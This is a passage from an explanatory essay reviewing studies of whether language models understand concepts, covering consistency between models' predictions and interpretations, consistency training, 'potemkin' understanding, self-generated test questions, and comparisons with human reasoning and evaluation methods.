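Zheng and colleagues used this to check each model's answers against each other. They described 12 situations and asked how likely Robin was to make each of four remarks in each one, which shows what the model predicts a speaker will say. In separate queries, they gave the model a remark and asked how likely it was that Robin had been in each situation, which shows how the model interprets a remark. If the model works out its interpretations from its predictions, the two sets of answers should be consistent.

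The models' answers as speakers often didn't match their answers as listeners. In one kind of situation, Robin has seen the inspection results for a glass skywalk and knows they show it is safe, but fear makes her believe it isn't. As speakers, most of the models expected her to say that the skywalk isn't safe, and ruled out "The skywalk is safe, but I don't believe it is." As listeners, the same models took that sentence as a sign that Robin might be in this situation. When they answered directly, the four model families accepted, as listeners, 2% to 34% of the situations they had ruled out as speakers. When they reasoned first, they accepted 27% to 58%. Three of the 12 models were consistent in every situation when they answered directly, and one of those was also consistent when it reasoned first.

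Zheng and colleagues counted a small probability as zero if the model gave similar ones to remarks that Robin clearly wouldn't make. This is a sensible way to remove noise, but it may have made some reasonable answers look inconsistent. Suppose a model gives Robin an 8% chance of saying Moore's sentence in the skywalk situation and almost no chance in any other. If she says it, the model should conclude that she is probably on the skywalk, but the test would mark that answer as inconsistent if the 8% had been counted as zero. The study didn't give people the same test, so we don't know how consistent their answers would be.

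### Applying a remembered rule

Zheng and colleagues also read 1,741 pieces of the models' reasoning about Moore's sentence. When the models had no information about Robin's situation, 70% of the pieces simply invoked a rule and rejected the sentence. Qwen3.5 and Haiku mentioned Moore by name in more than 89% of theirs. When Robin was reading aloud or frightened on the skywalk, the models usually accepted the sentence by reinterpreting it, for instance by taking its first half as a report of what the worksheet said. They never worked out what Robin could properly assert from her evidence and beliefs. The researchers conclude that the models learned the paradox as a fact about sentences, not a requirement on speakers, though they caution that written reasoning may not show how a model reached its judgement.

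Applying a remembered rule isn't obviously a failure of understanding. A nurse may remember that patients on a certain drug mustn't eat grapefruit. If that is all she knows, she doesn't understand why, and she can't say whether oranges are safe. If she remembers that grapefruit stops the body from breaking down the drug, she can work out much more. She is still relying on something she remembers, but nearly everyone who understands the interaction learned it from someone else.

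Sometimes the models' reasoning only identified the sentence as a case of Moore's paradox, which doesn't explain why it is absurd. But about half of the reasoning included the premise that a sincere assertion implies belief. The absurdity follows from that premise, and philosophers give the same explanation. A model that relies on the premise should accept the sentence when Robin isn't asserting anything, and most of the models did.

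Claude Haiku 5.5 seems to have held on to the rule too firmly. It invoked the rule every time it reasoned about the skywalk, and about half the time the rule led it to reject Robin's remark. The researchers count this as a mistake because, on their view, Robin's evidence entitles her to say that the skywalk is safe. But some philosophers think people should assert only what they believe, and they would side with Haiku. The nurse's case suggests that a fairer test of whether a model understands its rule would be how it handles cases where nobody disputes the answer and the rule's usual examples don't help. For example, Robin might be acting in a play or dictating someone else's letter.

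If giving reasons is part of understanding, these models do quite well, apart from the mismatch between their expectations of Robin and their interpretations of her. Someone who thinks understanding depends on the internal process will want to know whether the rule really produced the judgement, and the written reasoning can't show that.

### Training for consistency

Developers can train a model to give consistent answers. Elazar and colleagues did this with BERT in the same study that measured the problem. Alongside its ordinary training, they added a penalty for predicting different words after two wordings of the same statement. Suppose BERT gave NBC a probability of 0.7 and ABC 0.3 after "Seinfeld originally aired on", but 0.2 and 0.8 after "Seinfeld premiered on". The penalty adds up how far each set of probabilities departs from the other:

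penalty = KL(first ‖ second) + KL(second ‖ first)

KL is a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. The penalty here is about 1.1, and it would be zero if the probabilities were the same for both wordings. The training made BERT more consistent, even on kinds of fact it hadn't covered, so the model had learned more than a list of matching sentences.

However, the penalty does not depend on whether the answer is correct, so it is also zero when the model is equally sure of the wrong network both times. Training with this penalty can therefore make an inconsistent error consistent, and a method like C3, which detects wrong answers by their inconsistency, would then miss it.

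Training on reworded questions also makes a paraphrase test weaker evidence of understanding. Suppose that, before such training, 90% of systems that understand would pass the test, compared with 30% of those that only follow patterns. If a system is equally likely to be either kind, a pass raises the probability that it understands from 0.5 to 0.75. If training raises the pass rate of pattern-following systems to 80%, a pass raises that probability only to about 0.53. These figures are invented, but a pass will be weaker evidence after training unless the training also turns pattern-following systems into ones that understand. Outsiders seldom know how many rewordings a commercial model has trained on, so they can't easily tell which of the two probabilities is closer to the right one for that model.

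If a model has been trained to answer reworded questions consistently, testers can recover some of the test's value by using changes that the training is unlikely to have covered, such as an irrelevant sentence, a rare language or a newly invented fact. They can also include questions that look alike but have different answers. For example, "Will a magnet lift this steel clip?" and "Will a magnet lift this steel-coloured plastic clip?" share most of their words, but the answer to the first is yes and to the second no. Rewarding consistent answers doesn't teach the model this difference, and too much of this training may lead it to give both questions the same answer.

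## Whether a model can apply what it states

GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. When asked to fill in the last word of the third line in a verse whose first line ended in "out", it chose "soft". It was then asked whether "out" rhymes with "soft", and it correctly answered no.

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) calls failures of this kind potemkins, after the Potemkin villages, which were supposedly only façades. A model can state a rule consistently, in any wording, and still fail to apply it, because stating a rule doesn't require using it. Hills's account of understanding also requires people to handle similar cases, which reproducing premises doesn't test.

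### Why exams work on people

A teacher can usually tell whether a pupil understands haikus by asking for a definition and perhaps a few examples, without testing her on every possible poem. Mancoridis and colleagues think this works because people misunderstand concepts in only a few, predictable ways. A pupil who believes that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables, instead of five, seven and five, will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one well-chosen question can reveal her mistake.

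To make this precise, they treat an interpretation of a concept as a function *f* that gives 1 for every piece of text that fits the concept and 0 for everything else. The correct interpretation is *f*\*, and *H* is the set of interpretations that people might have. A keystone set *S* is a smallest set of questions for which

if *f* is in *H*, and *f*(*x*) = *f*\*(*x*) for every *x* in *S*, then *f* = *f*\*

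In other words, nobody can answer all the keystone questions correctly and still misunderstand the concept.

For simplicity, suppose people misunderstand haikus in only two ways. The table shows which of three poems each judge would accept as a haiku.

| Judge | 5-7-5 poem | 5-8-5 poem | 4-4-4 poem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who understands haikus | Yes | No | No |
| Someone who thinks haikus go 5-8-5 | No | Yes | No |
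| Someone who accepts any three-line poem | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An imaginary model | Yes | No | Yes |

The 5-8-5 poem is a keystone by itself, because only the person who understands haikus rejects it. The model also rejects it, but wrongly accepts the 4-4-4 poem. A model has potemkin understanding if it answers every keystone question correctly but gets some other question wrong. The question it gets wrong is called a potemkin.

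An exam written for people is a valid test of a model only if models misunderstand things in the same ways people do. Ten yes-or-no questions allow 1,024 patterns of answers. People produce only a few of these patterns, but a model might produce any of them.

*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, objects that students memorise definitions and pass exams without understanding much. If so, a definition isn't a keystone even for people. The formal argument still holds, because it only specifies what a keystone would have to be. But the experiments used definitions as keystones. Nobody has listed the ways people misunderstand a sonnet, for example, so nobody can prove that any particular set of questions is sufficient to show understanding.

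### Defining and using 32 concepts

The researchers chose 12 literary techniques (such as haiku and analogy), 9 concepts from game theory (such as the zero-sum game) and 11 psychological biases (such as the sunk cost fallacy). They asked seven models to define each one: Llama 3.3 70B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2-VL 72B. The researchers graded the 224 definitions themselves and found 94.2% correct.

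The models then had to use the concepts in three tasks. The first was to classify things as examples or non-examples of a concept. For literary techniques and game theory, the models were given five true examples and five false ones. For the biases, they were given posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and the correct answer was the majority verdict of three psychologists. The second task was to generate an example under constraints, such as including dialogue and the word "gravity". The third was to edit something so that it became an example or stopped being one, for instance by filling in the missing part of a haiku.

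The potemkin rate is based on the share of these tasks that a model got wrong when it had defined the concept correctly.

| Model | Classifying, published rate | Classifying, share wrong | Generating | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 0.57 | 29% | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| Claude 3.5 | 0.49 | 25% | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4o | 0.53 | 27% | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 0.54 | 27% | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.57 | 29% | 0.38 | 0.36 |
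| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.47 | 24% | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Qwen2-VL | 0.66 | 33% | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| Overall | 0.55 | 28% | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The two classifying columns differ because the team doubled the error rate for that task. Random guessing gets half of all yes-or-no questions wrong, so a doubled rate of 1 means that a model did no better than chance. The team did not double the other two rates, because a model can't complete tasks such as writing a sonnet by guessing at random.

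The LessWrong post halves all three columns, giving overall failure rates of 0.28, 0.20 and 0.20. Only the first is right. The detailed results show that the other two columns should not be halved. Each model generated and edited at most 11 examples involving biases, so a single failure gives a rate of at least 0.09. Llama 3.3 had a rate of 0.10 for generating and Gemini 2.0 had a rate of 0.09 for editing, and half of either would be less than one failure.

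In the conference version of their paper, Mancoridis and colleagues give two different overall classifying rates, 0.44 in the main table and 0.55 in the breakdown by subject. The seven models' rates average 0.55, so 0.44 looks like a mistake.

The team also tried a stricter keystone. They counted a model as understanding a concept if it passed the keystone and then answered ten more classification questions correctly. The average was 0.19 when the keystone was only a definition, and rose to 0.40 when the model also had to classify four examples correctly first. Getting all ten right is demanding, since a model with an independent 85% chance of answering each question correctly would do so only about 20% of the time. Even so, a correct definition and four correct classifications were a poor guarantee that a model would answer the next ten questions correctly.

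### What the tasks required

Some of these failures are weak evidence about whether a model understands the concept. Gemini 2.0 and Qwen2-VL failed every time they had to generate a game theory example, while no model failed more than 27% of the time for biases. One of the game theory tasks was to invent a game with three options for each player, no repeated payoffs and an exact number of Pareto optimal outcomes, meaning outcomes where nobody can do better without someone else doing worse. Even an economist who understands Pareto optimality would probably want to work this out on paper.

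At least one constraint seems impossible to meet. As worded in the paper, the prompt could require that no number appear twice, even across players. But in a symmetric game the two players' payoffs mirror each other, so every number has to appear at least twice.

The editing rate also mostly reflects game theory, which accounted for 630 of the 791 edits. The models disagreed with the psychologists' majority verdict on 31% to 41% of the Reddit posts, but whether a stranger's post shows a bias such as "naive cynicism" is partly a matter of opinion.

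The gap remains when we set these cases aside. On literary techniques, where most of the answers are clearer, the models still misclassified 20% to 33% of the examples after defining the technique correctly. I would not put much weight on the exact overall rates, but the basic finding seems right for these models.

### When a model contradicts itself

A model that fails to apply a concept may have a consistent but mistaken idea of it, like the pupil who thinks haikus have lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables, or it may have conflicting ideas. To tell these apart, Mancoridis and colleagues asked nine models for five examples and five non-examples of each concept, then asked each model whether each of its own answers was an example. The pupil would accept all her own haikus even though they are wrong, but a model with conflicting ideas would reject some of its own examples.

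A second test started from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions. When a model answered a question correctly, it had to write five more on the same concept, answer them, and grade each answer in a separate query. It also had to add a subtle error to each answer and grade the altered version, so that it couldn't score well by approving every answer. The team counted a potemkin whenever the model rejected its original answer or approved the altered one.

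The table halves the scores in the conference version to give plain percentages, so 50% is chance.

| Model | Contradicted its own examples | Graded its own answers unexpectedly |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 9% | 41% |
| Claude 3.5 | 31% | 18% |
| GPT-4o | 32% | 23% |
| o1-mini | 8% | 33% |
| o3-mini | 1% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 5% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 6% | 19% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2% | 25% |
| Qwen2-VL | 6% | 41% |
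| Overall | 11% | 31% |

The team argues that the second test gives a lower bound on how often models misunderstand concepts. A model that rejects its own answer misunderstood the concept either when it answered, if the rejection is right, or when it graded, if the rejection is wrong. The test misses wrong answers that the model approves, so the true rate should be higher.

This assumes that every disagreement comes from a misunderstood concept, which the paper's own example makes doubtful. Claude Sonnet 4, which isn't among the nine models in the results, considered a case in which one person's father's grandfather and another person's mother's grandfather were brothers. The model answered that the two people were third cousins, then graded this answer as incorrect. The answer was correct, because the brothers' parents are great-great-grandparents of both people, and people whose closest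 shared ancestors are great-great-grandparents are third cousins. The model may have misunderstood the concept when it graded, but it may also have miscounted a generation, as people often do with family trees.

Asking again would help distinguish a misunderstanding from a slip, because someone who misunderstands cousins will usually repeat the mistake and someone who miscounts usually won't. Without repeated attempts, slips inflate the rate. A model that understood everything but slipped in 5% of its answers and 5% of its gradings would reject about 9.5% of its ordinary answers. To reach 31%, it would have to slip about one time in five at each step, so slips probably aren't the whole explanation.

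The planted errors are also an imperfect test of understanding. A grader may miss one through carelessness, or may rightly approve the answer because the alteration left it correct. If half of Gemini 2.0's gradings were of altered answers, it could have reached its 43% by grading all the unaltered answers as expected and missing 86% of the planted errors.

The two tests also rank the models very differently. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 contradicted their own examples most often but had two of the three lowest rates on the second test, while o3-mini almost never contradicted its examples but had a middling rate on the second test. The tests covered different subjects, which may partly explain this. Still, the second test is better described as giving a lower bound on errors of any kind than on misunderstood concepts.

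### Questions drawn from a model's own explanation

In *Explain-Query-Test*, Asgari Taghanaki and Monteiro (2025) had a model explain a concept, write multiple-choice questions based on its explanation, and then answer them in a fresh context, where it couldn't see the explanation. They used 20 concepts from each of the 14 subjects in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, with 20 questions per concept, including paraphrases. They tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 405B and o1-preview.

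The models generally did worse on these questions than on MMLU-Pro itself, and their scores fell most in subjects where they had done best, such as biology and psychology. Asgari Taghanaki and Monteiro infer that high benchmark scores can hide a shallow understanding. But we would expect much of this pattern from any two tests whose scores are only loosely related, and the correlation here was 0.361. If scores on both tests were equally spread out, we would expect a model that scored 20 points above average in biology on MMLU-Pro to score only about 7 points above average on the new questions.

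The same figure counts against the paper's suggestion that the method could rank models without an outside test. The correlation accounts for only about 13% of the variation in scores, although the abstract calls it strong and the results section calls it moderate.

A bigger difficulty is that the model also writes the answer key. Suppose it explains photosynthesis in three stages, then generates a question about how many stages there are. A biologist who hadn't read the explanation might reasonably answer two and be marked wrong. Asgari Taghanaki and Monteiro accept that explanations and questions may contain flaws, but argue that these don't matter because the explanations, questions and answers all come from the same internal knowledge. Their argument is less convincing because they also treat a low score as evidence of a flaw in that knowledge.

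Slips probably explain less here than in the potemkin tests, because the models mostly chose the same option in every wording of a question. They averaged between 0.85 and 0.97 on a consistency measure that gives 0.25 for four different answers to four wordings and 1 for four identical answers. If a model keeps choosing an option that its own key marks as wrong, it may have a stable error, or the key may be wrong. A tester could find out more by showing the model its explanation again. If it then chose the answer in the key, the question was probably fair and the model had failed to recall or use what it had written.

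### Newer models

Nobody seems to have published a repeat of either test on models released in 2026. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook from October 2026, still relies on the 2025 results when it discusses potemkins.

*Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026), the closest recent work, tests whether models can judge definitions. The models sometimes rejected correct definitions, although the researchers had expected them to have trouble only with falsified ones. The models could tell when a term appeared in the wrong context, but often failed to detect that part of a definition was missing. The researchers conclude that models know the terms well but have only a superficial grasp of how they relate. Failing to judge definitions is different from failing to use a concept one can define, but a correct definition is weaker evidence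 of understanding if the model can't reliably tell good definitions from bad ones.

Reasoning before answering helped in some of the potemkin tests. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, misclassified 9% of the game theory examples, compared with about 24% for DeepSeek-V3. But R1 did worse at editing, failing 52% of the time overall, compared with 36% for V3. Many of today's leading models reason before they answer, so the 2025 rates are a poor guide to how often they would fail.

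### Competence and performance

In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2026) distinguish performance, which is how closely a system's behaviour meets a standard of success, from competence, which is its capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. They give the examples of a student who knows the material but fails an exam because she is nervous, and one who knows nothing but passes by cheating. They complain that researchers readily doubt a model's successes but seldom ask whether something irrelevant caused its failures. Their argument also applies to potemkins, though they don't discuss them.

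A test may require abilities other than the one it is meant to measure. Hu and Frank, for example, studied whether models know that "every child has studied" is better English than "every child have studied". Asking a model which sentence was better often gave worse results than comparing the probabilities it assigned to the two sentences. The question required the model to make an explicit judgement about grammar, and people can speak grammatically without making such judgements.

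A model may also be unable to do enough computation to apply what it states. One experimental model can process a sentence repeatedly before it answers. It had to fill in the blank in a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and needed larger jars because the "___ were too big". It favoured "jars" after a few rounds and "glow sticks", the correct answer, after more. Finally, one process in a model can interfere with another. The small network that learned to add by rotating angles still made mistakes after it had developed this method, until later training removed the answers it had memorised.

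In one case, GPT-4o correctly stated that any two sides of a triangle must together be longer than the third. But when asked for a possible length for the third side of a triangle with sides of 7 and 2, it answered incorrectly. Any length between 5 and 9 would have been correct. The prompt told it to give only the number, so it had no room to work the answer out, which could explain the error.

The rhyme is harder to interpret. GPT-4o's later answer shows that it had the information to reject "soft". Millière and Rathkopf could say that it was competent but had to choose a word without checking it. Mancoridis and colleagues say that no person who gave that explanation would give those answers. Letting the model try several words before choosing would help decide between these interpretations. If it then found a rhyme, the original failure was at least partly one of performance.

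It isn't always clear which demands are irrelevant. Models can solve analogies such as "ABC is to ABE as MNO is to what?", but Lewis and Mitchell found that models did much worse when the alphabet was scrambled. Webb and colleagues replied that the scrambled version requires counting positions, which models do badly without a tool. One could likewise say that a model understands haikus but can't count syllables. This is plausible for a person who knows what a haiku is but reads Japanese poems badly. But if a model needs help with every step of applying a rule, it is hard to say what its competence consists of.

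Some failures depend more on the wording than on the rule. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that GPT-4 decoded messages in the same simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the message was a likely sentence, but only 13% of the time when it was an unlikely one. People also misread improbable text, but the textbook considers this difference too large for a system with a robust grasp of the task. Reasoning models do much better, though the probability of the message still affects their accuracy.

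Millière and Rathkopf also warn against assuming that a method is worse because people don't use it. Potemkins are still failures, because the answers are wrong whatever method produced them. The argument that exams written for people may not work on models requires only that models err in different ways from people, not that human methods are better.

### People who can't explain what they use

People misreport the reasons for their choices and also overrate how well they can explain things. In *The misunderstood limits of folk science* (2002), Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zippers and flush toilets, then to write a detailed explanation and rate their understanding again. The second ratings were lower, which suggests that many people discovered how little they could explain only when they tried. The drop was smaller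 for knowledge of facts and procedures.

These people could use a zipper but not explain it, which is nearly the opposite of GPT-4o's failure to use a rhyme scheme it could explain. The studies therefore show that people, too, can have one of these abilities without the other, but not that people have potemkins.

The closer human parallel is the student who can recite a definition but not apply it. Such students are common, but Mancoridis and colleagues didn't give their tasks to people, and the LessWrong post's author wishes they had. In response to a related worry, that the tasks may be too hard, the team gives examples of mistakes that people who understood the concept wouldn't make. Those examples show that some of the models' mistakes are strange, but they don't show how often people would fail across the whole set of tasks. The post's author guesses that people would fail less than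 20% to 30% of the time, and still regards the results as some evidence that models generalise badly.

A fair comparison would need two groups of people. The first would be people who can define a concept without help. If they almost never failed to apply it, definitions would be good keystones for people, as the team assumed. But hardly anyone can define "anacoluthon" (a sudden break in a sentence's grammar) without having studied rhetoric, so this group would be unusually well trained. The second group would read the definition just before the test, which is closer to the position of a model that can easily produce definitions. This group might make many of the same mistakes as the model.

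For the biases, the team already had data that could give a rough human error rate. Three psychologists had judged each post with the definition in front of them, so the team could count how often each one disagreed with the other two.

A fair comparison would also give people and models the same instructions and practice. Lakretz and colleagues found that people handled deeply nested sentences better than models did, but the people had received training and feedback and the models had not. When Lampinen gave models a few examples first, they did as well as people or better. In the potemkin tests, matching the conditions would mean giving time to think and something to write on to both groups or to neither group. Each person and model would also need to attempt each task several times, to distinguish misunderstandings of a concept from slips.
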